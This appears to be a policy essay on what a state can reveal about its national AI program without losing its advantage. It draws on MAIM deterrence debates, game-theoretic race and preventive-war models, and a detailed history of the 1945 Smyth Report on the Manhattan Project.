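# Which facts about a national AI program can be revealed without losing a competitive lead

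## Why a state would reveal anything, and what it could lose

A national AI program consists of the companies, laboratories, data centers and government agencies through which a country develops advanced AI. A government can disclose facts about its program, such as how many chips the country has, when a new model goes into training, or what that model can do. Rival governments study such facts closely, and they study private firms too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) recall that Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from the Google-owned company DeepMind, by treating the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

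Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run AI, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A training run is the continuous use of a large group of chips to produce a model. It starts with pretraining on large datasets and continues with post-training, which shapes the model's skills and behaviour. The run produces the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, including whether it has dangerous abilities.

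A rival sees only part of a state's AI program and may assume the worst about the rest. If it fears that the program will soon give the state a decisive advantage, it has a reason to speed up its own program or attempt a preventive attack, using sabotage or force to stop the state's program first. Even a mistaken fear could prompt this. Patell and Guest think it quite unclear whether AI could ever let one state overpower a nuclear-armed rival, but they still worry that a government might act on the suspicion that it could.

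American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes considers how the United States and China might behave as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) approaches. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him on what a "laggard state", in this scenario the United States, could do about a leader, from infiltration and cyberattacks to bombing data centers. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese news item whose headline attributes the idea to American panic, highlights his advice that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency start assessing what intelligence they would need to strike Chinese data centers.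 Planning for a strike therefore already includes working out what the attacker doesn't know, and the target partly controls how much the attacker can learn.

### The threat of sabotage as a reason to open up

The best-known account of where these fears lead is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival acquire superintelligence alone, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured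 destruction.

They describe hostile acts in order of escalation. The first is espionage, in which agencies read a developer's internal messages and break into its employees' phones. Next is covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with weights or training data, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure. After that come open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then physical strikes, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They argue that burying the data center would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still betray the project.

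The trigger for an attack matters most for disclosure. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack whenever any rival *believes* that a project poses an unacceptable risk. A harmless program that looks dangerous is then as exposed to attack as a dangerous one, so its owner benefits from showing that it is harmless. They also claim that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand transparency from one another, including inspections. Both sides could want this, because an attacker that can tell a superintelligence project from a data center serving a consumer chatbot can leave the data center alone. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, under which unarmed overflights helped each side show that it was not hiding missile deployments, and they suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting.

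### Whether a rival can see enough to act

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised the main objections to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND. Mazarr repeated them in early 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and added an alternative. He finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI progress that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many incremental steps, faster in some fields than in others, so no spy's report could identify the moment to strike. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and the commentary called the outcome a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

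He also doubts the threat itself, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He argues that the nuclear analogy counts against MAIM, since the Cold War did not become a nuclear war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

In Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the two powers would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress and would back this with transparency and public assurances. Each would also improve its intelligence on the other and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important element is resilience, meaning defences, backups and recovery plans good enough that an attack on a country's AI systems, or an attack using AI, would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a similar strategy around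 resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

Mazarr's list of resilience measures includes hiding, concealing and dispersing AI infrastructure, which is in tension with the transparency he asks for. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of heavy fortification could persuade a rival that something dangerous is under way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence, warns that if projects become secure against spies and hackers, only the threat of missiles remains and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable.

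Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the RAND commentary in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), before Mazarr wrote his essay. They accept that poor visibility could set off a premature attack, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whatever doctrine states adopt. They propose a threshold, the "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI with no human researchers involved. They say that in most projections the recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves a rival time to respond. The threshold does not have to be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. In their view, a state that hardens its program and dismisses every request for transparency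 would confirm that it is belligerent.

That last step seems too quick, because a government may refuse an inspection to guard its methods, and a rival that reads the refusal as aggression makes the mistake Mazarr fears. Both camps want states to show each other more, but they disagree about what would get a state to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that nobody will rush into verification without a strong cause, and that fear of sabotage is one. Mazarr would start from a mutual promise.

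Hendrycks and Khoja think that no American assurance of peaceful use would comfort Russia. Patell and Guest criticise that position for ignoring deliberate efforts to build trust. An adversary may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to destroy the adversary's independence. Given these doubts, a modest gain in confidence may be enough to keep the adversary from seeing war as worthwhile. Patell and Guest are much less hopeful about an adversary that is already certain of American supremacy, since a promise made today may not bind a government that AI has since made far more powerful. Estimates of the danger of a preventive attack vary widely, and Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and RAND work such as Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced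 Artificial Intelligence* at the low end.

### What there is to lose

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that the information that would show AI development is harmless may also compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

Model weights are the most obvious loss. A thief who copies them can run the model the same day, and adapt it, without doing any research. Training data is another, since a rival could train its own models on a good dataset. Revealing where chips are located helps a rival attack rather than catch up. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to impose costs. Satellites can find the biggest sites anyway, so the sensitive facts are mostly where the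 smaller sites are and which building does which work.

Algorithmic insights are the hardest to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that draws on twenty experts, defines them as novel techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and an inexpensive method for tuning a finished model.

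Whether an insight leaks depends a lot on its size, because someone can memorize a trick that fits into a few sentences but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. It also depends on how many people have access, and many techniques are useless until a large number of engineers apply them. The medium determines what a spy has to do. One training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memory, which exposes it to hacking, document theft and friendly conversation. Leakage also depends on observability, or whether outsiders can infer the technique from the product. A subtle change to training may leave no visible trace, but anyone who uses a reasoning model can notice that it works through a problem before it answers.

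Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote about theft, but a government drafting a public statement has to consider the same properties, because even one paragraph can reveal a small insight.

The insight's value to whoever gets it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else finds it independently, which can take weeks or years. More valuable insights do not seem to be easier to protect. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

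This is why a compact idea can matter more than a stolen model. The idea improves every model the rival trains afterwards, while the stolen model becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, per year. A rival that obtained a full year's worth of such insights could do with 100,000 chips what had previously taken it about 280,000. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If an adversary had acquired the method before its inventors published it, the method alone would not have given the adversary a model to deploy, but it could have made each of its later language models far more usable.

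The rival still needs chips, data and engineers to use what it learns. The Chinese company DeepSeek used good methods to get more out of its chips, but it still needed a large stock of them. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, at least partly because of algorithmic innovations. DeepSeek reported a compute cost of $5.6 million for the final training run, but that figure excluded all the earlier experiments, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

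### Reassurance, leakage, acceleration and the four questions

Reassurance is how much a disclosure reduces a rival's fear, and so its reason to attack or race. Leakage is what else the disclosure gives the rival: methods, knowledge that something works, or targets for theft and attack. Acceleration is the extra effort or speed the disclosure provokes in the rival's own program, even when no method leaks. A government that announces an impressive result may leak nothing and still frighten its rival into doubling its AI budget. Patell and Guest note that such fear could also push foreign governments into more reckless development. Game theorists have modelled when openness calms a rival and when it provokes one.

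Any proposed disclosure can face the same four questions.

- Which fear does it answer? A low chip count speaks to the fear that a program is about to race ahead. It does nothing for the fear that the program's owner would abuse a lead once it had one.
- Can the rival check it? Satellite images can confirm that a large data center exists. Nothing comparable can confirm a pledge never to use AI against another country's independence.
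- What could the rival do with it? A floor plan that shows the cooling system would help a saboteur. A national total of chips would not tell the saboteur where to go.
- Would the rival learn it anyway? Once a company sells a reasoning model, every customer can see that the approach works, so a government that keeps quiet about it protects very little.

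## How information changes a rival's behaviour: four models

Game-theoretic models seem at first to give conflicting predictions about what happens when one competitor learns more about another. In one model, a state attacks its rival because it cannot see what the rival is building, while in another, two teams cut corners on safety because each can see exactly how close the other is.

### Secret arming and preventive war

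In traditional accounts of preventive war, a country grows stronger for reasons nobody chose, such as a booming economy, and its declining rival attacks before it is too late. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power instead come from a decision to invest in weapons, which a rival can deter with threats. If the rival sees every investment, it can threaten to attack as soon as one begins, so the state does not invest and nobody fights. If the state can hide its investments, it may arm in secret and present its rival with the finished weapon. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

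Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival loses 3 if it attacks and 10 if it lets the state finish its weapon. It then does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of secret arming is above 30%. Its initial estimate is 50%, and its spies find nothing. If those spies would catch 90% of secret programs, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 9%, and the rival holds back. If they would catch only 20%, the estimate is still about 44%, and the rival attacks, even if the state is not arming.

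Iraq before the 2003 invasion resembled the second case. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but American intelligence agencies still concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that the programs continued. Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

### Why the state does not simply open up

Coe and Vaynman (2019), who give that account of Iraq in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think hidden information cannot be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can let inspectors in. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would exploit them in its attempts to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow.

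In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. In each period the monitor either attacks or offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to try to arm in secret. A deal must make honesty pay better than cheating, which requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and k is what the attempt costs. G is how much better off the cheater would be after success than after punishment. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and δ is the weight of the next period relative to this one. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ satisfying the condition the transparency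 requirement.

The model also implies an upper limit on openness, called the security requirement. Inspectors may learn where a base is weak or recruit informants, which improves the monitor's chances if it goes to war. Past some level of openness, the monitor would rather fight using what it has learned than keep the deal.

Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 10 in total over time. A war today would leave the monitor with 6 and the other state with 3, and destroy the remaining 1. Once armed, the other state could expect 7 from a war. Each attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in five, and a benefit next period is worth 90% of the same benefit now. If inspections revealed only attempts to arm, a detection rate of 61% would be enough to deter cheating. Now suppose that spies alone detect 30% of attempts, and that every extra ten percentage points of detection shifts 0.05 of the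 expected value of war from the inspected state to the monitor. Any detection rate between about 66% and 92% then supports a deal. If the shift is 0.1 instead, deterring cheating requires a detection rate of at least 71%, but the security requirement allows no more than 61%, so no level of openness supports a deal, even though both states would gain from one.

Without this transparency-security trade-off, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because perfect monitoring would leave the monitor no worse off after a betrayal than if it had never signed. Coe and Vaynman therefore amend Debs and Monteiro's conclusion, arguing that uncertainty about arming leads to war only if the monitor cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees.

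The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors are looking for and what else is at the site. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces. Small items that resemble civilian goods require more intrusive inspection, and any inspection is riskier at a site that holds other secrets. An AI program has both problems, since the same chips can serve a consumer chatbot or train a military model, and the data center that houses them may also hold the weights and training code. Mazarr's proposal that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI progress targets the right problem, but under the model's assumptions, neither can make such a promise binding.

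### When knowing more makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models accidents and leaves out war. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a capability between 0 and μ, uniformly at random, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

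Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the better one can tell that it is probably ahead. It picks a safety level of 0.8, wins, and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows that the other team is 0.1 behind and would give up all its safety to win. The leader must then lower its own safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 90%. If the second team's capability were 0.4 instead, making both capabilities public would cut the risk from 20% to zero, because the leader could take every precaution and still win.

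Publicity therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Averaged over every possible draw of capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
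| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, because no team then has reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Even so, the risk is 50% at e = 1 and μ = 1. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. With two teams, the chance that both are weak shrinks in proportion to the square of μ. When capabilities are public, danger requires only that the top two teams be close, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to μ. This is why the risk in the second row is so much higher when capabilities are public.

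When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, as the third row shows and the text acknowledges. This contradicts the abstract's claim that danger grows the more teams know about each other.

### When public information raises risk, and when it lowers it

In that race the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add to the model for a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

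exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The parameter m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. If two states are evenly matched and one gives up 0.1 of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% when m is 10, but only to 55% when m is 2.

This model compares a race in which capabilities are public with one in which each state knows only its own. Public information raises the risk of disaster when decisiveness (m) and enmity are both high, and lowers it when decisiveness is low enough. In the worked example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the effect reverses at m = 6. As m approaches zero, the difference disappears because neither state gives up any safety. States that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

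Luck has a larger effect when each state knows the other's capabilities, because the danger then comes from near-ties, where a small cut in safety most improves a state's chance of winning. Once luck weakens that advantage, both states quickly become more careful. A weak state that knows only its own capability has less reason to change course, so it keeps taking risks it might have abandoned had it known the leader's position.

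Openness sometimes adds little risk. At the same values of μ and enmity, the limiting formulas for an infinitely decisive race give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals with a historical case. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, and its air force already believed the country was far behind, so it rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. A credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the rush. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, was public and the Americans were close behind, so it started the space race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Most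 states without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are and do not try to catch up.

These examples illustrate the model but cannot test it. The missile and space races involved the same two countries at the same time, yet the missile race counts as a wide gap under secrecy and the space race as a narrow gap in the open.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American officials could forecast roughly how long a bomb would take, and spending rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a belief in rapid, predictable progress as a sign of high m. When they wrote, many experts still expected transformative AI to be decades away. Forecasts have shortened a lot since, so by their own test the case for revealing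 who leads has weakened.

A disclosure may raise m if it shows what it takes to succeed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race to superintelligence and suggests that certainty about the capability required might encourage a confident frontrunner to race. When the requirement is uncertain, neither side can be sure of winning.

In all these races, budgets are fixed and a state can go faster only by giving up safety, so the model does not cover states that speed up by spending more. The states also do not choose what to reveal.

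### Uncertainty breeds war, certainty breeds haste

Debs and Monteiro find that openness keeps the peace, while Armstrong and colleagues find that it can make racing teams more reckless. Both can be right because they model the disclosure of different kinds of facts. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state reveals a decision that it can reverse or never take, so a rival that sees the decision can deter it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams reveal a capability assigned by chance. Threats can't change that capability, and each team that learns it finds out only how hard it must race.

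In these models, openness can cause a war or prevent a race, depending on whether the disclosed fact is a choice that a credible threat can deter. Suppose that the team with a capability of 1.5 could attack the team with 1.6. At full enmity, the weaker team regards losing as no better than a disaster, so knowing that it is about to lose gives it a reason to strike. Openness then causes a war, much as in traditional accounts where a country's power grows whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose instead that each team decides whether to race, and that each can see the other's decision and punish it at once. Neither team then gains by entering the race, so openness keeps both out.

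This works only if the threat is real, which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes. If Mazarr is right to doubt the threat, a government that sees its rival start to sprint can do little except sprint too, and the models of haste describe its behaviour better.

An AI program that says "we have not begun a training run above this size" is disclosing a choice, and a rival that can check the statement can respond if the choice changes. A program that says "our best model is three months ahead of yours" is disclosing its position in the race, and a three-month lead is small enough to encourage the rival to speed up and try to overtake it. Many disclosures reveal both. A count of chips, for example, reflects past decisions to buy them but also shows who is ahead today.

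A wide lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning to control it, finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. Under intense hostility, however, a larger gap can raise the risk, according to earlier modelling by Stafford and colleagues that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

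The rival may also be uncertain about the other state's goals, which it can't learn from information about capability alone. In the model of *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state does not know whether a rising one is hostile. It can contain the rising state in limited ways short of war, which makes feigning friendliness less rewarding and real cooperation easier to believe. Preventive war is rational in this model only when the declining state *knows* that their goals are incompatible. Doubt about intentions can therefore preserve peace, even in situations where doubt about secret weapons would endanger it.

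Leaders also misjudge how much they know. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's military makes war less likely when the evidence justifies that certainty, but can make war more likely when leaders overstate how precise their estimates are. He expects this error most often where a government excludes its diplomats from the estimates or its leader has no combat experience. Publishing a figure with no error range could encourage the same mistake.

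### When showing a capability is worth losing it

Some capabilities stop working once the other side knows about them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet navy would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover part of the ability. Yet a capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, and a rival is likely to doubt a claim made without evidence.

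Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a secret military capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives an example of each choice. Canopy Wing, an alleged American program of the early 1980s, would have disrupted Soviet command systems in a war. The Americans hid it because nothing could replace it and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness cheaply. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio. It had other ways of listening, and new codes and procedures would have been expensive for the Soviets.

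Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, replies to Green and Long that a state can show what a weapon does while withholding the technical data that would help an enemy defeat it. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false details about how it worked.

Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes revealing just enough about a weapon to make competitors waste money on countermeasures. A rival that knows of this practice has reason to doubt a reassuring statement about AI if it cannot check the statement, even if it is true.

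Green and Long's two considerations also apply to a government that wants to look less threatening. It can reveal a fact without losing its lead if the lead does not depend on keeping that fact secret, or if the rival would be slow to use it. A compact algorithmic insight may meet neither condition.

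## The Smyth Report of 1945: written rules for releasing atomic secrets

Green and Long write about single capabilities, but in August 1945 the United States had to decide what to reveal about an entire weapons program, the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb in extreme secrecy. On 12 August, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima and three days after Nagasaki, the War Department published a long technical history of the project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of Princeton's physics department, wrote it, and it is usually called the Smyth Report. In a 2017 essay also titled *The Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that he knows of no other concise history of a secret weapon that came out within days of the weapon's first use.

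### A limit on what half a million people could say

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the project's senior scientific administrators, wanted a public account because citizens would soon have to decide what to do about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, wanted one to help protect the remaining secrets. About half a million people had worked on the project, and many would want to talk after Hiroshima. Groves feared that without a clear boundary, the secrets would come out through many small leaks. Staff could discuss anything in the report but had to keep everything else secret, and his foreword threatened violators with prosecution under the Espionage Act.

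Groves had already banned local press coverage of Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, but the ban only prompted reporters to investigate. He found that a limited official story usually satisfied them. He also wanted Smyth to name more people, because scientists who felt denied credit might reveal secrets while trying to claim it, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*.

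Smyth began work in the spring of 1944. He first wrote a fairly complete draft, including passages he expected to be cut. The physicist Richard Tolman later checked the final version paragraph by paragraph against written rules. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had doubts to the end. In his diary for 1 August 1945, transcribed by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), he wrote that he and his advisers would "much prefer not to issue such a paper" if they could prevent reckless statements by independent scientists. Since they could not, Groves considered publication the "lesser evil".

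British officials strongly resisted the release at a meeting the next day, according to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, and a wartime agreement required their consent. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish such a document. Groves and Conant persuaded him that publication might be necessary to protect the really essential facts. President Truman approved the release on 9 August.

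### Three tests for a fact

The earliest written version of the rules is Groves's letter to Smyth of 21 May 1945. Quist's *Declassifying Classified Information*, part of a handbook on government secrecy, gives the wording. The rules set three tests, and a fact could pass each in either of two ways.

- Interest: the fact was important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
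- Deduction: competent scientists generally knew the fact already, or they could deduce or guess it from what was known, combined with the knowledge that the project had succeeded.
- Production: the fact had no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or a group of fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Quist reads the rules as requiring a fact to pass all three tests. However, the wording he prints has an "or" between deduction and production, and Wellerstein summarises the rules as requiring only that a fact be already known, fairly obvious, or irrelevant to production. This looser reading seems to fit the book better. Smyth revealed which methods of making bomb material had worked on an industrial scale. That plainly bore on production, and fifteen people in a college laboratory could not have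 established it, but a physicist who had heard about Hiroshima might well have guessed it.

By 31 July, the drafters had changed the wording from facts that "can be deduced" to facts that "will surely be deduced". Wellerstein calls such changes very slight. This one made a large difference to the written rule, since a clever reader can deduce many things that most readers never will, but it came too late to have much effect on the manuscript, which was already finished.

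In applying the deduction test, the censors assumed that readers already knew the project had succeeded. In 1962, Smyth explained why this mattered in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, his first printed comment on the decision. Before the American project got under way in 1940, scientists knew that neutrons could split uranium, that this released more neutrons, and that an explosive chain reaction might follow. They also understood the principles of every method the project would later use to separate uranium isotopes. They did not know whether any of this could produce a practical weapon until Hiroshima showed that it could, which Smyth called "the great disclosure". The censors then had only to judge what each further fact would add for a reader who knew the weapon worked, which is close to asking whether a rival would learn that fact anyway.

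Outsiders could deduce a good deal about the bomb project. Early in 1945, before any bomb had exploded, seven Indian scientists visiting the United States asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Project security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had worked out for themselves what the Americans were doing. After the war, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had never worked on the bomb held seminars to reconstruct the physics behind the Smyth Report. They submitted a book in 1946, according to a letter in *Princeton Alumni Weekly*. Security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and officials persuaded them to drop their discussion of implosion, which set off the Nagasaki bomb by using explosives to squeeze its plutonium core. Smyth had left implosion out of his report, so the group had evidently gone beyond his text.

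None of the rules concerned reassuring rival countries. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged openness on Roosevelt and Churchill during the war but persuaded neither, and he later argued that only a free exchange of information could prevent a nuclear arms race. Groves published to control his own staff and the American press, so the case offers much better evidence about leakage than about whether disclosure reassures a rival.

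### What the censors took out

The chapter on gaseous diffusion shows which facts the rules let Smyth release and which they kept secret. In this process, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers. Uranium-235, the lighter isotope used in the Hiroshima bomb, gets through slightly more easily. Smyth explained the principle and included basic calculations, but he did not describe how to make the barriers, which the United States still largely keeps secret. He only hinted that the gas corrodes equipment badly, and he omitted the remedy, a layer of nickel. Wellerstein notes that the chapter could look detailed to an untrained reader because Smyth did not mark the gaps.

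Groves kept the nuclear physics from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but removed the approaches to the weapon's design. He also wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, reasoning that an average scientist could not repeat this work without unobtainable materials. Smyth told the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that he was "not entirely clear" how to apply this criterion. The criterion does follow from the production test, however, because keeping a fact secret would delay a rival who could not easily rediscover it.

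The resulting report misled readers by emphasizing physics, and many later histories repeated that emphasis. Chemists and metallurgists complained to Smyth for years that he had written them out of the story. The security rules contributed, because a history limited to releasable facts will overstate the role of whatever is easiest to release. But physicists also ran much of the project and tended to see the bomb as theirs.

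### The Russian edition and the missing sentence

Soviet translators worked quickly and had a Russian text of the Smyth Report in type by mid-November 1945. A railway publishing house issued it on 30 January 1946 in about 30,000 copies, many of which went to scientists and engineers in the Soviet bomb program. The historian David Holloway records several occasions when people in the program consulted it to see how the Americans had dealt with an obstacle.

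Copies of the report travelled well beyond the program. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein retells a story from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who read the report over two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners in Moscow. One of them, the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, had been in prison for a year and knew nothing of the bomb, but he filled in parts that Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or misunderstood. Historians treat Solzhenitsyn's book with some caution, but if the story is true, it shows what an expert can deduce from an incomplete account.

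The Russian edition also contained a sentence that the Americans had tried to withdraw. The army's first printing, of about 1,000 copies, had a paragraph on reactor "poisoning", which happens when some fission products absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor's chain reaction going. Smyth wrote that an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles" (reactors). Groves had considered the matter a borderline secret. The sentence did not appear in the Princeton University Press edition of September 1945.

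The Russian translators said they had worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their text included, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had screened the report in great detail and that the information was certainly compromised. Most of the other changes were cosmetic, such as full names in place of initials, so a reader who compared the editions would have found one substantial cut and could infer that American officials regretted publishing that sentence more than any other.

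This inference is weaker than it looks because the Americans did not remove the sentence consistently. One reader of Wellerstein's blog compared several copies and found it in the 1945 British edition and even in a 1947 US government reprint. The translators could have taken it from the British text without noticing any deletion, so its presence in the Russian translation proves only that the deletion failed to hide the fact.

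The sentence revealed a serious problem to reactor designers, but not the substance responsible, a form of xenon, or how strongly it absorbs neutrons. In 1962 Smyth still listed the xenon effect among the major secrets his report had kept, and said it had "very nearly prevented" the operation of the plant, almost the same words the censors had deleted.

### Did the book give away too much?

Groves worried about revealing technical details but not the outline, which he thought anyone could soon learn from newspapers. Critics at the time thought the outline was the more dangerous disclosure, because a country that followed it would discover the details along the way. Lewis Strauss, one of the first members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the army, called publication "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Dwight Eisenhower complained in late 1952, as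 president-elect, that the book had disclosed the exact locations of the production plants, which an enemy could target.

The critics were partly right about the outline. Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work, but it did not show which ways of making the fissile material were worth paying for. Knowing this can save a program years of work on a method that fails. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear program, thought such knowledge was invaluable to any country starting out, even when it covered only basic principles. He still thought publication was wise on balance, because complete silence would have made people eager for information and then led to uncontrolled leaks.

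Smyth defended publication partly by citing espionage, since the discovery of spies in the project had removed any doubt he had about publishing. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, similarly argues that other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to work out the details themselves, except that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the Nagasaki design. Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how much either published or stolen information had helped, but he guessed that both mattered less than known principles and the certainty of success.

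An intelligence service has to restrict access to stolen documents to protect its source, but every engineer can read a translation of a published book. Even if the Smyth Report told the leaders of the Soviet program little they didn't already know, it may have helped the program by letting them share the information with thousands of other people.

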